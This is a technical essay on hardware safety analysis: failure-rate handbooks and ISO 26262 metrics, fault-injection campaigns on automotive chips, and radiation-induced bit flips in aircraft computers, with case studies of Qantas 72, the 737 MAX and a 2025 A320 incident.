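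Engineers who still use the handbook often know its faults. *Embedded Readout Electronics R&D for the Large PMTs in the JUNO Experiment* (2020) finds it too pessimistic for modern chips and checks its results against FIDES, a newer handbook. For spacecraft, *Reliability Guidelines on Failure Rates for Space Electrical, Electromechanical, and Electronic (EEE)* (Kosinski, Schow and colleagues, 2024) recommends using data from orbit first, then life tests, then handbooks. ISO does not rank its three sources this way.

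An error in the base rates affects PMHF and the single-point fault metric differently. If a handbook doubles every rate for the steering chip, PMHF doubles to 4.6 FIT but the single-point fault metric stays at 99.54%. The single-point fault metric does change if the handbook is wrong about only one part. For the failing version of the chip, with 97% coverage of its logic, if another handbook gives the logic 100 FIT instead of 200, the residual rate falls to 3.3 FIT out of 400, the metric rises to 99.18% and the same chip passes.

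### What a target of 10 FIT can mean

Taken literally, 10 FIT is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. A million cars running 500 hours a year would have about five such failures a year. To show this rate by testing, with 70% confidence, a company would need about 120 million hours without a dangerous failure. A thousand units running day and night would take almost 14 years to reach that total. Tests at high temperature speed up some kinds of failure, but according to Rajaram they cover only the silicon, not its interaction with the package.

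No one can therefore measure the figure before sale. After sale, a million cars would accumulate enough operating hours within months, but a flipped bit leaves no damage for an investigator to find.

ISO states that the PMHF targets have no "absolute significance" but are useful for comparing a new design with existing ones. The aim is a risk similar to that of systems already in use and known to be safe. ISO considers handbook failure rates conservative and set the targets to match, so a company that uses field data may need a stricter target. On this reading, 10 FIT is a basis for comparison calculated from handbook rates, not a prediction, and the real failure rate may be much lower.

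This defence works well for comparing two versions of one chip. If engineers add a second core and use the same base rates for both versions, most errors in those rates affect both results, and the comparison still shows roughly how much the core helps. Comparing chips from two makers is riskier, since one maker may use SN 29500 and the other IEC TR 62380. Rajaram advises using one method consistently and stating every assumption. Handbooks are also least reliable for new technology, where comparison with older, trusted designs matters most.

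Companies nevertheless use the targets to decide whether a design passes, and ISO lists pass/fail criteria among the purposes of the two percentage metrics. The difference between 9 and 11 FIT is far smaller than the disagreement between handbooks, so it is weak evidence of which design is safer. ISO partly allows for this by letting a company that misses a target argue that its design is still safe.

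The comparison also depends on the diagnostic coverage, which engineers often estimate before the design is finished. Changing the handbook cannot correct an error in that estimate. In one example from Stohmann and Ferlini, engineers assumed 99% coverage for two memories, which gave a single-point fault metric of 99.0%. When they simulated faults, coverage of the larger memory was only 88.3%, which lowered the metric to 91.6% and raised the residual rate to more than eight times the estimate.

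## Injecting faults into car chips

The simulation that lowered Stohmann and Ferlini's coverage estimate is an example of fault injection, in which engineers deliberately introduce faults into a chip or a model of it and count how many the safety mechanisms detect.

ISO 26262 recommends fault injection at ASIL A and B and highly recommends it at C and D, according to *Functional Safety Verification For ISO 26262*, a tutorial by Rich, Mahatme and Nitzan from NVIDIA and Synopsys. These recommendations are in Part 5, which covers hardware. Part 11, ISO's guidelines on semiconductors, adds advice on what to vary in a fault injection campaign and how to use the results. Even where fault injection is "highly recommended", a company may use another method if it can justify the choice, although Kaja, in a doctoral thesis on automating safety verification, treats fault injection as mandatory.

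Engineers inject faults mainly to confirm the diagnostic coverage they assumed in their analysis. They can often calculate coverage for error-correcting memory from the mathematics of the code, but they can't do this for a software self-test, because its coverage depends on which circuits its instructions exercise.

Injection also shows whether each safety mechanism reacts in time. Suppose unwanted steering torque becomes dangerous 20 ms after a fault, and the motor takes 5 ms to shut down. The mechanism then has 15 ms to raise an alarm. A lockstep comparator needs only a few clock cycles. A self-test that runs every 50 ms could catch the same fault up to 35 ms too late, so engineers can't count on it to prevent this hazard.

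Engineers use a similar technique against systematic faults. Rich and colleagues describe testing the quality of ordinary verification tests by planting bugs in the HDL code, for example by changing an "or" to an "and", and seeing whether the tests catch them. The campaigns described below instead measure the quality of the chip's protection.

### A campaign step by step

*Functional Safety Workflow of Internal IP (NPU) Within Large Automotive IC*, by Likhopoy, Park and colleagues from Samsung and Siemens, describes a whole fault-injection campaign on a neural processing unit, the part of a car chip that runs neural networks on camera images. The team raised the 90% target for ASIL B to 91.21% to allow for a margin of error. Most of the unit's logic relied on a software self-test that compares a checksum of the unit's output with the correct one, with a watchdog in case the unit hangs.

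**Choosing the fault model.** A stuck-at fault holds a wire at 0 or 1 and represents permanent damage. A bit flip inverts a stored bit until the circuit next overwrites it. A transient pulse briefly inverts a wire and matters only if a storage cell captures the wrong value. Likhopoy and colleagues used only stuck-at faults.

Payne (2021) notes in *Safety Architecture Verification, ISO 26262* that a gate with two inputs and one output has three places for a fault. Each can stick at 0 or 1, so a million such gates have six million possible stuck-at faults. Transient faults also differ by when they occur, so a chip with 100,000 storage cells has 100 billion possible single-bit flips in a test lasting a million clock cycles. Efody calls the number of combinations practically infinite in *Whose Fault Is It* and proposes sampling them.

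Engineers can shorten the list of faults before simulating them. Some faults are duplicates. An AND gate outputs 0 if either input is 0, so an input stuck at 0 has the same effect as an output stuck at 0, and engineers need to simulate only one of them. Other faults are in circuits whose outputs are unused. In one processing block, Likhopoy and colleagues' tools found 454 such faults in a list of 4,694. A formal tool can also trace the circuit backwards from its outputs and alarms to find the logic that can affect them, called the "cone of influence". Engineers can remove any fault outside it.

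Engineers should test lockstep cores with a workload that resembles the software the car will run, because the workload determines which faults have an effect. To evaluate a software self-test, they should inject faults while that test is running, because the test is the safety mechanism. The self-test also has to be short enough to run in the car without delaying normal work.

Engineers first run the workload once without faults. During this "golden run", they record the alarm signals and the observation points, which are the signals where a failure would show, usually the block's outputs. They then repeat the run with one fault at a time and compare the signals with those from the golden run. Likhopoy and colleagues saved time by storing the chip's state after start-up and restoring it for each fault. They also ended a run as soon as the fault had both reached an output and set off an alarm.

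**Classifying the results.** There are four possible outcomes:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault reached an output** | Dangerous but detected | Dangerous and undetected |
| **Fault did not reach an output** | Detected before it had an effect | Undecided: harmless, or the test did not bring it out |

The undecided faults take the most work. In one block, the first tests detected only 37% of the faults. Many of the rest were hidden by extreme input values, because a fault that would increase a number has no effect when the number is already at its maximum. The engineers switched to mid-range values, bypassed functions that masked small differences, and detected 90% of the faults in the fifth round. In another block, they started with real application software, which detected 38%, and needed eight rounds to reach 82%.

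To update the metrics, the engineers weight each block's result by its share of the failure rate. They then replace the estimated coverage in the FMEDA with the measured value, as Ansys' *Fault Injection Support for IP Design Analysis* instructs. The neural processing unit scored 91.49%, just above its target.

Testing for latent faults requires two injections. Siemens' *It's not my fault!* describes injecting one fault to trigger a safety mechanism and another into the mechanism itself, to see whether a second check detects that the mechanism is broken.

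### Models, emulators and real chips

Engineers can inject faults into a model or into hardware, and the more detailed models take longer to run.

| Method | Speed | Where faults can go | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor model | Fastest simulation | Registers, caches and memory | Has no gates or wires |
| HDL simulation | Slower | Any signal in the code | Omits gates that synthesis adds later |
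| Gate-level simulation | Slowest | Any gate or wire | Seldom practical for a whole chip running long software |
| Emulation | Close to real time | Signals prepared in advance | Shows less of what happens inside |
| Physical injection | Real time | The finished chip | Hard to aim and observe |

*CHAOS* (Vinciguerra, Russo and colleagues, 2026) adds fault injection to gem5, a widely used open-source processor simulator. The tool can flip bits in registers, caches and memory, or hold them at a fixed value. Because it runs whole programs, it can distinguish a crash or a timeout from silent data corruption, where the program finishes normally but gives a wrong result. Silent corruption is the most worrying of the three in a steering chip, because a watchdog will usually detect the other two.

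Tang, Mu and colleagues (2025) report in *ERASER* that safety work usually uses HDL simulation because gate-level simulation is too slow and instruction-level simulation is not accurate enough. It is less clear how much accuracy the faster models lose. Kaja cites one study in which the same kind of injection gave different results in a processor model, an HDL model and a gate-level model, and another that found 100% agreement between a fast model and a gate-level model. The researcher in the second study had added gate-level information to the fast model, which may explain the difference.

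As a compromise, Kaja's own method converts only the module that receives the faults into gates and leaves the rest of the design in HDL, which keeps the simulation reasonably fast. Equivalence checks confirm that the conversion has not changed the design. *ENFOR-SA* (2026) applies a similar idea to neural network accelerators by simulating only the array of multipliers in HDL and running the rest of the network as ordinary software.

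An emulator loads the design into reprogrammable hardware, which then behaves like the future chip. According to *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026), this is fast enough for large campaigns that would be impractical in simulation. Emulators have usually given engineers little control over when a fault occurs. In *NAIL* (2025), Sehm, Ewert and colleagues built small circuits into a processor to inject faults only when it is in a chosen state, such as when it is using a particular register. The circuits added less than 1% to the hardware.

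Physical injection disturbs the real chip, for example by exposing it to radiation or varying its supply voltage, so the results don't depend on the accuracy of a model. But as Sehm and colleagues point out, engineers can usually control and observe only the pins unless the chip has built-in test access. Weaknesses found at this stage are also expensive to fix because the chip has already been made.

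### How many faults to inject

Few companies can simulate every fault in a large chip, so they inject a random sample. Garg and Sonavane (2024), in *Methodology for Efficient Fault Injection using Random Sampling*, give the usual formula for its size:

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t²p(1 − p)))

Here N is the number of possible faults, p is the coverage the engineers expect, and e is the margin of error they will accept. t depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%.

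Suppose a chip has 10 million possible faults, and its engineers expect 99% coverage and want to measure it to within 0.1 percentage points. Then t²p(1 − p) is 0.0380 and e²(N − 1) is 10.0. Their ratio is 263, so the sample size n is 10 million divided by 264, or about 38,000 faults. At one minute per fault, one processor would need 26 days to test the sample and 19 years to test all 10 million. With 100 processors, the sample would take about six hours.

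The size of the chip hardly affects how many faults the engineers need to sample. For a chip with a billion possible faults, the sample would grow by fewer than 200. The expected coverage, which is a guess, has a much larger effect. If the true coverage is 90%, the same 38,000 faults give a margin of 0.3 points, and the engineers would need about 334,000 to get back to 0.1.

The formula assumes that every fault on the list is equally likely to be selected and that nothing else changes between samples. Garg and Sonavane drew three samples of 3,600 faults each from the roughly 40 million in a car chip and calculated a margin of error of 1.19 percentage points. The samples gave coverage of 86.8%, 84.7% and 79.7%. Chance would almost never produce a seven-point gap between samples of that size. Garg and Sonavane attribute the gap to an uneven spread of faults across the chip's blocks, but random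 sampling already accounts for that, so the tests or the selection probably differed as well.

The engineers then divided the 3,600 faults among the blocks according to failure rate. The graphics processor, with 30% of the failure rate, received 1,090 faults. This change is sensible because the safety metrics depend on failure rates, not on how many wires a block has. The new samples gave 95.8%, 93.7% and 92.1%, which still differ by more than the stated margin. The engineers had also aimed new tests at individual blocks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the sampling.

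### Making campaigns faster

Simulating a fault mostly repeats work the simulator has already done in the fault-free run. Tang and colleagues found that about 90% of the time spent re-running blocks of HDL code for a fault was redundant. Older simulators skip a block if the fault has not changed its inputs. Their simulator, ERASER, also skips a block if the changed input makes no difference at that moment. For example, if a block outputs A when a switch is on and B when it is off, a fault in B has no effect while the switch is on.

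In tests on ten designs, ERASER measured the same coverage as a leading commercial simulator and was 3.9 times as fast on average. It was slower on one design, an encryption circuit with little code that ERASER can skip. A 3.9-fold speedup would reduce the 26 days above to about a week. However, the largest of the ten designs had only 40,000 cells, while Garg and Sonavane's chip had about three million gates.

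The same group then spread the work over several processor cores. Existing methods ran only about four times as fast on 16 cores as on one, because some faults affect far more of the circuit than others, which leaves many cores idle. *RIROS* (Tang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) splits the largest tasks between cores and lets idle cores take work from busy ones. On 16 cores, the simulator was 7 times as fast as the best research tool and 11 times as fast as a commercial one.

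Formal analysis can shorten the fault list before simulation. Kaja describes a method by Bağbaba and colleagues for transient pulses in gates. It finds which storage cells could capture each pulse and injects the faults there, which cut the number of faults by a factor of tens to hundreds. The gain depends heavily on the task. Likhopoy and colleagues used formal analysis on the stuck-at faults that their tests of the neural processing unit had left undecided, and it settled fewer than 3% of the faults on any block's list.

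*A Novel Approach for faster diagnostic coverage closure*, by Lenka, Kumar C and colleagues at Samsung, describes a reusable library of more than 5,000 short self-tests intended to save time. Each targets one function of a processor, such as multiplication or branching, so a new project can start with tests that already reach most of the logic. They report results for only one test, of loading and storing data, which detected 7% of the faults in the part of the processor that executes instructions. They expect much higher coverage from the full library and say it works faster than their previous tests, but give no figure for comparison.

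The watchdog caught nine-tenths of the faults detected in this test, but under 2% in the car chip that Cha and colleagues tested. A mechanism's share of detections in one test is therefore a poor guide to its value in another chip, or even under a different test.

Machine learning could help choose which faults to inject, but so far this is mainly a proposal. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* suggests reinforcement learning, in which a program picks faults one at a time and earns a reward based on how much coverage each adds relative to the effort it takes. The paper also suggests a second kind of model to predict how faults spread through the circuit, but it reports no experiments.

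The proposed reward could also work against the purpose of the campaign. If detected faults raise coverage, the program can maximize its reward by choosing faults that are easy to detect. A reward for finding undetected faults would be more useful, but the engineers would still need a separate random sample to estimate coverage, because faults picked for being unusual do not represent the full list.

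Language models have been evaluated on a different task, choosing which sensors should fail in a vehicle test. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch (2025) gave several models written safety requirements for a vehicle, and the best, GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of 97.5%. They then ran the generated tests on a real control unit connected to a simulated car. However, an engineer still decided when each fault should occur, and the models had only five sensors to choose from, which is much easier than choosing among millions of wires in a chip.

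### How a campaign can mislead

The margin of error accounts only for random sampling error. A campaign can have a small margin and still produce an estimate far from the chip's real coverage, for several reasons.

A fault-injection campaign can miss dangerous faults if its workload does not represent how the chip will be used. In the ERASER trials, the share of faults that reached an output ranged from 28% in a small processor to 99.9% in an encryption circuit. Both the designs and the test inputs differed, so a low figure may only mean that the test left much of the circuit idle. If the processor runs different software in the car, faults that had no effect in the campaign may become dangerous.

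Engineers can make a result look better by treating undecided faults as safe. After the last round of tests on the neural processing unit, Likhopoy and colleagues used expert judgement to classify some of the remaining faults as safe. Without those decisions, the weighted score would have been about 87% instead of 91.49%, and the unit would have missed its target.

Some of the decisions are easy to defend. A broken counter that engineers use only for debugging won't corrupt an image. Others depend on which test was run. The paper suggests that a fault in a memory cell can count as safe if the test never reads that cell, and so can a wire stuck at 1 if its correct value was 1 whenever the test used it. But the car's software may read that cell or need a 0 on that wire. The experts also classified faults in unused features as safe, although the paper warns that software engineers generally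 don't guarantee that a feature will stay unused.

Faults that really are harmless can also distort the figure. In the unit's control block, the tests detected only 241 of 4,582 listed faults, yet the block scored 63% because the score also counts 2,663 faults that the tools had identified as harmless. Safe faults do count toward the single-point fault metric, but diagnostic coverage should include only dangerous ones. Leaving out the 2,663 gives 241 out of 1,919, or 13%, although some of the undetected faults may also be harmless. If an engineer entered 63% as the coverage in an FMEDA that lists safe faults separately, those faults would count twice.

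Dropping undecided faults from the calculation has a similar effect. In the trial of Samsung's test library, 6,347 of 55,448 testable faults changed the processor's behavior so much that the simulator could not classify them, and Lenka and colleagues left them out. This hardly changes a coverage of 7%. But if the full library detected 99% of the remaining 49,101 faults and none of the 6,347, the true coverage would be 88%. A watchdog would probably catch many of the excluded faults because they disturb the processor so much, but this needs to be checked.

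A safety mechanism can also become tuned to the sampled faults. In the example with 10 million faults, each fault in the sample represents about 264 on the full list. If engineers study each fault the self-test missed and add an instruction to catch it, coverage of the sample will rise towards 100%. Coverage of the other faults will rise less, because some of the new instructions catch only the fault they were written for. Engineers can correct for this by measuring coverage on a fresh random sample once the test is final. Likhopoy and colleagues revised their tests over as many as eight rounds and do not report a final run on new faults.

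Injected faults may differ from real ones. Most campaigns inject one fault at a time, so they never test a voltage dip that affects both lockstep cores or three flipped bits in one memory word. A stuck-at fault also does not reproduce the effect of a worn transistor that delivers the right value too late.

Engineers can inject several faults at once, but to weight the results they need to know how often such combinations occur. Simulation can't provide that frequency, so the evidence has to come from chips in service or from tests that expose real chips to particle beams.

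## Bit flips and other transient faults in aircraft computers

Cosmic rays, which are fast charged particles from the Sun and from outside the solar system, hit molecules in the upper atmosphere and produce showers of other particles. At airliner cruising altitudes, neutrons do most of the harm to electronics. *Comparative Analysis of the Aeronautical Certification Process Against Nonionizing Radiation* (Ferreira and Federico, 2022) puts the particle flow at these altitudes at about 300 times its ground-level value.

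### How a particle flips a bit

A neutron has no electric charge, so it usually passes through a chip without effect. Occasionally one hits an atom's nucleus, and the collision sends charged fragments through the silicon, where they free electrons. If a memory cell collects enough of that charge, its stored 0 becomes a 1, or the reverse. Slow neutrons can have the same effect by reacting with boron-10, which many chips contain, according to EASA's *Single Event Effects on Aircraft Systems caused by Atmospheric Radiation* (2021).

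Upsets are more likely at high latitudes, because Earth's magnetic field deflects fewer of the particles that arrive near the poles. When the Sun is most active, about every 11 years, more particles come from the Sun, but fewer reach Earth from outside the solar system. In *Single Event Effects Mitigation Techniques Report*, a study for the FAA, Mutuel (2016) points out that denser circuits and lower voltages make chips more sensitive, and that larger memories contain more bits that could flip.

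During a solar storm on 11 November 2025, radiation at cruising altitude rose to nearly ten times its usual level, and scientists estimated that aircraft memory could suffer about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, a Belgian solar research centre. At that rate, a computer with one megabyte of memory would have an error about every 17 hours. If the error rate is proportional to radiation, the same computer would have one roughly every 170 hours on an ordinary day.

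Engineers call all such events single event effects, and a flipped bit is only one kind:

| Effect | What happens | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Single event upset | One stored bit changes | Error correction, or the next write |
| Multiple bit upset | One particle changes several bits | Spreading neighbouring bits over different words |
| Single event transient | A brief pulse runs through the logic and may end up in a storage cell | Filtering, or repeating the calculation |
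| Functional interrupt | A strike disturbs a control register or clock, and the chip misbehaves or locks up | Resetting the chip or switching it off and on |
| Latch-up | A strike causes a short circuit that lasts until the power goes off | Cutting the power before the chip burns out |

Most of these effects are hard to count because they leave no damage. The crew reports a malfunction, but the equipment works when mechanics test it on the ground, so the mechanics log "no fault found". Ferreira and Federico cite an estimate that particle strikes explain a significant share of such entries, but add that the industry has neither studied nor recorded them well.

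### Protecting the data

Error-correcting memory repairs only one flipped bit in each word. Designers therefore interleave the words, assigning neighboring cells to different words so that one particle is unlikely to flip two bits in the same word. The computer can also "scrub" its memory by regularly reading it and correcting errors before a second particle hits the same word.

Dewi Daniels, a software safety engineer, notes in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026) that the registers and cache inside the processor may have no such protection. A wrong bit can also affect a calculation before it is corrected, and Mutuel recommends duplicating the hardware where a function must not be interrupted.

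Daniels describes redundancy as the main protection in aircraft. Three channels, or three processor cores, can vote on each result. Airbus's flight control computers instead pair a command channel with a monitor channel. If the two disagree for long enough, the computer gives up control and another takes over. Both arrangements protect only the functions that the channels compare.

EASA required the computers that raise and lower the Airbus A380's landing gear to have protection in software as well as redundant hardware. Daniels's team kept three copies of each critical value, one of them with every bit inverted. The number 5 would be stored as 00000101, 00000101 and 11111010. If a particle changes the first copy to 10000101, the program can invert the third, check that it matches the second, and restore the first. The inverted copy also exposes a fault that writes zeros over all three, because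 the third copy of a real zero would be 11111111.

Programmers can also reduce the effect of a flip through small coding habits. Suppose a loop stops when its counter equals 100. If a flip changes the counter from 50 to 114, the loop keeps running. Testing for "100 or more" would stop it. Daniels lists this test among the practices recommended in DO-248C, a companion to the aircraft software standard, along with filtering input data and frequently rewriting the processor's settings.

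Satellites often carry radiation-hardened chips, but airliners don't, because such chips are bigger, heavier and slower and use more power. Mutuel found that every protection reduces speed or needs more space or power, and that none covers all the effects in the table. Designers therefore have to decide what most needs protecting. Daniels's team used a hazard analysis to list the critical data for the A380 landing gear, and any data missing from that list would have had no extra copies.

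### What applies instead of AC 20-152A

The FAA's circular on electronic hardware excludes single event effects. Because the particle strikes that cause them are random, engineers can instead include these effects in the system safety assessment, which checks the whole system against its probability targets.

In Europe, the guidance for doing this is EASA's certification memorandum CM-AS-004, issued in January 2018. It replaced a section of an older EASA memorandum on electronic hardware. Mutuel had already set out a full process for the FAA in 2016, drawing on EASA's earlier guidance:

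1. **Choose the equipment.** Engineers analyse any equipment that could contribute to a catastrophic or hazardous failure condition.
2. **Estimate the rate.** They list the sensitive chips and their protections, and estimate how often strikes will cause an error that gets through. The figures can come from datasheets, service records, fault injection, or tests that put a chip or a whole unit in a particle beam.
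3. **Compare it with other failures.** If the rate is less than a tenth of the equipment's ordinary failure rate, they can treat it as negligible. For a display that fails once in 100,000 hours, that means less than one such error in a million hours.
4. **Redesign if necessary.** If the rate is higher, they check whether the whole system still meets its safety target. If it doesn't, they change the chip or add protection.

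Mutuel advises against using DAL to choose which equipment to analyze. Several items can share responsibility for preventing a catastrophe, and one of them may be only DAL C. An analysis limited to levels A and B would omit that item, even though a particle can hit it as easily as any other.

The process assumes normal radiation levels. A solar flare can raise radiation far above those levels for several hours and could affect several supposedly independent computers at once. Mutuel's report leaves this risk to flight planners, who can route aircraft away from high latitudes.

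No regulation is devoted to particle strikes. In 2011, *Incorporation of Atmospheric Neutron Single Event Effects Analysis* reported that particle strikes could cause several orders of magnitude more faults in digital systems than permanent failures do, yet safety assessment methods did not require engineers to consider these strikes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Single event effect general risk to avionics* also found no specific certification requirement, although EASA had asked the A380 and A350 applicants to consider bit flips.

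Authorities can still require an analysis of particle strikes under the general safety rule for aircraft systems, which covers malfunctions and damage from external sources, but the rule doesn't specify how thorough the analysis must be. Ferreira and Federico contrast this with lightning and strong radio signals, for which regulations and FAA circulars together set out test environments and require more rigour for more dangerous failures. For particles, they found mainly guidance documents, including SAE International's *Development of Atmospheric Neutron Single Event Effects Analysis* (2018), which gives an example process. They criticise the main documents for not scaling rigour to the severity of the failure.

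### Qantas 72, October 2008

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth. One of its three air data inertial reference units, which supply speed, altitude and attitude to the other computers, began sending intermittent wrong values. Two minutes later the nose dropped so suddenly that almost everyone without a fastened seat belt hit the ceiling. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. The accident injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously, according to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011).

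The faulty unit's processor module had probably combined the value of one measurement with the label of another. An altitude, for instance, might reach the flight control computers labelled as an angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle is too high, the wing stalls, so the computers respond to a high reading by lowering the nose.

The computers had a filter to prevent a false reading from doing this. Simulations by the ATSB's investigators and Airbus reproduced how it failed in the first pitch-down:

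1. All three units give consistent readings of about 2.3°. The computer uses the average of units 1 and 2.
2. Unit 1 jumps to 50.6°. The computer ignores the jump and uses the last good value, 2.3°, for the next 1.2 seconds.
3. The spike ends. If it had lasted more than a second, the computer would have rejected unit 1 for the rest of the flight.
4. A second spike is present when the 1.2 seconds run out. The computer returns to averaging the two units, and (50.6 + 2.3) ÷ 2 gives about 26°.
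5. The computer moves the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10° to push the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls have no effect on pitch.

The redundant flight control computers offered little protection because they all used the same filter. The command and monitor channels sampled the readings at slightly different moments, so they calculated different target positions for the elevators, and the first computer handed over control. The second pitch-down, which came from a computer that had taken over, was weaker because the accumulated faults had by then switched the system to a mode without one of the two functions that had pushed the nose down.

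Airbus designed the filter in 1991 and 1992 and changed it after the first flight tests. EASA told investigators that an authority would not normally look closely at such a change unless it resulted from a known or high-profile problem. Airbus's safety assessment considered spikes from a single unit but concluded that the filter could cope with any failure of one unit. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights but had seen very few on any one flight. Northrop Grumman, which made the unit, had not listed repeated, undetected spikes among the unit's possible failures.

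The requirement was therefore incomplete, and tests could easily miss the gap. The system would pass a test with one spike, or with two spikes one second apart if the later spike ended before the 1.2 seconds were up. The fault appeared only when the spikes were a particular interval apart, and Airbus told investigators that it could not test every combination of inputs to such a complex system.

DO-254 came years after the A330 was approved in 1993, and it probably would not have prevented the accident, because it covers hardware and the filter was software. DO-178B, an edition of the software standard that took effect after Airbus designed the filter, tells developers to determine the possible failure modes of incoming data, but they still have to think of the right failure. None of the guidance manuals and checklists in a sample the ATSB reviewed specifically mentioned multiple spikes.

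Investigators never established what triggered the fault in the unit. The fault occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation, first on the same unit in 2006, then in the accident, and then on a different unit in December 2008. Only the accident involved a pitch-down. Engineers later subjected the unit to vibration, heat and electromagnetic interference and found nothing relevant. The ATSB judged that the trigger was unlikely to have been a software bug, a hardware fault or interference, including from a naval radio station near Learmonth.

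The remaining possible cause was a particle strike. The unit kept misbehaving until someone switched it off, then worked normally, which would fit a functional interrupt. But the ATSB considered the evidence insufficient to determine whether a strike was responsible. SIDC overstates this finding when it says that investigators thought a strike extremely unlikely. The investigators suspected a rare trigger combined with a hardware weakness in a small number of units.

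The accident also fell within the permitted risk. Regulators classed the failure as hazardous, a category limited to one event per 10 million flight hours, and the fleet had flown 28 million hours with one such event. Airbus nevertheless redesigned the filter, and Northrop Grumman improved the unit's ability to detect the fault because it had little chance of removing an unknown trigger.

### The 737 MAX simulator test, June 2019

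In the Qantas case, investigators knew the effects of a fault and searched for its cause. With the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA instead introduced a fault to see whether pilots could handle it.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight control software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor readings. While the aircraft was grounded, the FAA re-examined its flight control computer. In June 2019, three FAA pilots used a Boeing simulator to test 33 scenarios that a random processor fault might cause. *Newly stringent tests spur major software change for 737 Max* (Gates, 2019) gives the fullest account.

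The testers flipped five bits on the processor, a number based on earlier analysis, and counted them as a single fault. They chose the bits with the crashes in mind. In one scenario, the first bit falsely indicated that MCAS was active, which disabled the switches that normally stop the horizontal tail from moving when a pilot pulls against it. The second moved the tail so that it pushed the nose down. The other three added further complications.

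On the first run, the pilots recovered by following the standard procedure for a runaway tail, but felt it had taken too long. FAA guidelines assume that a pilot starts to respond within three seconds if the autopilot is flying, and within one second if the pilot is. The three then flew the scenario again and deliberately let the fault run before responding. One of them lost the aircraft, and a source at the FAA told Gates that this pilot represented a typical US airline captain.

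Boeing had classified the failure as "major" because it assumed the crew could handle it. The FAA reclassified it as catastrophic, two levels higher, as The Air Current noted. The same early report said the processor had become overwhelmed with data and responded slowly, but a source familiar with the tests later told Gates that this was wrong.

Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight controls engineer, could not imagine the scenario happening in reality, and Dwight Schaeffer, a former Boeing electronics manager, called five independent flips extremely improbable. If five flips landed at random among only 1,000 bits, the chance of hitting one particular set of five would be about one in 8 trillion. Gates's source said the fault had never occurred in 200 million flight hours on the same computer in older 737s.

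FAA rules do not allow any single fault to be catastrophic, however rare it is. The source accepted that the scenario was theoretical, but said Boeing had to design for it because the company could not prove it would never happen.

The odds above assume that the five bits flip independently, but if the processor stores them in the same word, a single fault that replaces the word could change them all. Gates does not report where the bits were stored, so it is unclear how likely this was on the 737 MAX. The flying hours on older 737s suggest that such faults are rare, but those aircraft have no MCAS, so their record does not show what the fault would do on a MAX.

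The FAA's position was a better basis for a design decision. A probability calculation is only as reliable as its assumptions about what can fail together, and Airbus had also been confident that its filter could handle any single failure. A rule against catastrophic single faults still protects the aircraft when those assumptions are wrong. The fix was also practical because every 737 already had two flight control computers.

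The 737 Max's automatic systems had used only one of its two flight control computers on each flight, alternating between flights. Boeing had shown statistically that this was reliable, according to a source quoted in Krisher (2019), *Boeing Adds a Second Flight Control Computer on the 737 Max*. To fix the bit-flip scenario alone, Boeing could have had a second processor inside the same computer check the first. Instead, it chose to run both computers at once, with separate sensors, and compare their results. If they disagree, the automatic system takes no action and the pilot flies manually. This also protects against other computer faults and a faulty sensor.

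The test exposed a weakness in the original analysis, which relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recover. This weakness had little to do with radiation. Three pilots are too few to estimate how often airline crews would fail, but one loss was enough to show that the FAA could not rely on every crew to recover. The loss occurred only because the pilots repeated the test and responded more slowly.

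### The Airbus A320, October 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down without a command from the crew while at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as republished by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site.

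The French accident investigation agency BEA says in its notice *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably happened as control switched between two of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). JetBlue identified the second ELAC as the cause in its fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

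The NTSB sent the ELACs to their manufacturer, Thales, and other components to their makers. It was present when engineers examined the ELACs. The NTSB's account cites a preliminary assessment by Airbus that the design of the ELAC software may have contributed to the incident. The account does not mention radiation. The investigation was still under way when Daniels wrote about the incident in May 2026.

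In an alert to airlines on 28 November, Airbus said that the ELAC B computer was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software standard L104. AeroInside quotes Airbus as saying that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. EASA's directive required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, though it allowed a few flights without passengers to reach a workshop. In practice, this meant going back to the previous software standard, L103+.

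*Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft might need the fix. Most could get a simple software change from the cockpit, but people familiar with the work expected about 1,000 older aircraft to need new hardware. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed work by the start of December.

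SIDC says Airbus reached its conclusion by connecting real aircraft components to a simulator, testing several explanations and ruling out all but a particle strike. That is reasonable evidence, but it depends on whether the engineers thought of every alternative. The Qantas investigators also ruled out the other explanations they considered, but did not conclude that a particle was responsible.

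The solar part of Airbus's explanation is weaker. Solar particles usually arrive in bursts called proton events, and none was in progress in late October 2025. SIDC therefore considers an ordinary cosmic ray more likely. The powerful solar storm of 11 November came almost two weeks later, so it cannot have caused the incident.

If the computer were vulnerable only during solar flares, airlines could reduce the risk by watching the solar forecast and changing routes, as Mutuel's report suggests. If an ordinary cosmic ray can cause the same failure, the aircraft is exposed on every flight, and the analysis for normal radiation should have covered it. Replacing the software was the safer response in either case.

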